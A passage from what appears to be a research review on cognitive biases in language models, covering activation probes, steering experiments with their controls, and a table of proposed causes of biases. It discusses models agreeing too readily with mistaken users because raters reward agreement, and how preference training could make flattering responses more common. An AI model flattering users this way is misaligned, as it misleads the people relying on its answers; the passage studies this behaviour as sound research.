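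This improved design does not fully solve the problem. The probes still had to distinguish two instructions with different meanings, and a model must represent those meanings to follow the instructions. The probes did not have to predict whether the model would give a biased answer. High accuracy therefore shows that the activations contain information about the advice, but a model could represent the advice perfectly and still ignore it.

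Steering comes closer to a test of cause. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations for each kind of prompt and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, *v*. While the model answered new questions, they changed its activations *h* to

*h*′ = *h* − *αv*

where *α* sets the strength of the change. With the best settings, this reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32%.

Steering lowered Llama's scores on 25 tests of general ability by less than 1 percentage point on average. Qwen's fell by 19.0 points when it was steered against judgement biases and by 10.8 when it was steered against information-processing biases, such as sensitivity to the order of two texts. Both groups of biases required the strongest steering the researchers tried on Qwen. Steering against Qwen's preference for the first option in opinion questions lowered its scores by only about 1 point.

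A more serious doubt is that much of the improvement may come from disturbing the model's usual computation in almost any way, which could make its answers less consistently biased without correcting any particular error. In the controls, random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of biases worked about as well on the other families.

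Even if a direction passed these controls, researchers would know only that changing the activations in a certain way changes the answers. They still would not know whether the unsteered model relies on the same direction or which training stage created it. To trace its origin, they would need to look for the direction in copies of the model saved throughout training. Huang and colleagues also did not study confirmation bias, so their results are not evidence of where in a model it might arise.

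### How well the causes fit the pattern

The proposed causes differ in how directly anyone has tested them.

| Pattern | Proposed cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned models from the same pretrained model have similar biases | Something in the pretrained model | Tested by swapping instruction data; text not separated from size and design |
| Choices follow descriptions of human behaviour | Models copy what people reportedly do | Tested with text in the prompt, not in the training data |
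| Models agree too readily with users | Raters or automated judges reward agreement | Tested by training one small model; larger effects predicted by theory |
| Large models answer well-known probability questions correctly | Training text includes the solutions, or later training rewards correct answers | Conjecture |
| Agents expect to take longer than they do | Training text mostly describes human working times | Conjecture with some support from prompts |
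| Models lean towards "no" | Unknown | Copying people does not explain it |

The two better-supported causes, human text and rewards for agreement, can also work together. Pretraining could give a model many ways to respond to a mistaken user, including the flattering ones that people use, and preference training could then make the flattering responses more common. Shapira and colleagues' formula fits this account, because it describes training that only changes the probabilities of responses the starting model could already give. But none of these experiments followed one model through both stages. None trained a model to reason before answering either, so the effect of that newer kind of training remains unknown.

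Some explanations of human bias depend on motives that models may not have. People may defend a hypothesis to avoid looking foolish, or predict an early finish because they want to be done. Training with rewards could lead a model to give similar answers without giving it these motives. The models in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment gave too much weight to criticism, whereas someone trying to save face would probably dismiss it. This is consistent with the models having no desire to save face, but doesn't prove it.

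The absence of a wish to be finished could likewise explain why agents forecast long working times, but so could the human working times in their training text. To test whether a reward has the same effect as such a wish, researchers could train agents with a bonus for finishing quickly and check whether their forecasts shorten more than their actual working times.
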